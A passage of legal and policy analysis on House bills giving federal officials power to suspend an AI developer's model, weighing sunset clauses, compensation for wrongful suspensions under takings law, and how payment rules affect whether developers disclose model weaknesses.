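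A sunset is safer for a clause that displaces state law, as in the June draft, than for the stop power, because the states would regain their authority if Congress did nothing. Neither House bill has a sunset. Congress could require a public review of the stop power every two years without letting it lapse if members failed to agree.

Neither House bill provides compensation for a wrongful stop, and the Constitution probably would not require much. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property. A suspension of a few weeks would be even harder to challenge as a taking.

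Compensation can encourage people to report problems. The Department of Agriculture pays farmers for poultry it destroys to control bird flu, partly so that they do not hide an outbreak. An AI developer that expected to bear the whole loss from a mistaken suspension would have a similar reason to hide a weakness in its model. But officials who feared having to pay hundreds of millions of dollars might wait too long in a real emergency. Congress could limit payment to cases in which a court found that officials had lacked adequate evidence and that the developer had told them everything it knew.

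If the money came from the general federal fund that pays court judgments, officials would have less reason to hesitate, but also less reason to be careful. Paying Larkfield would not help the hospitals and businesses that had lost access to its model, but a hearing within days could restore their access.
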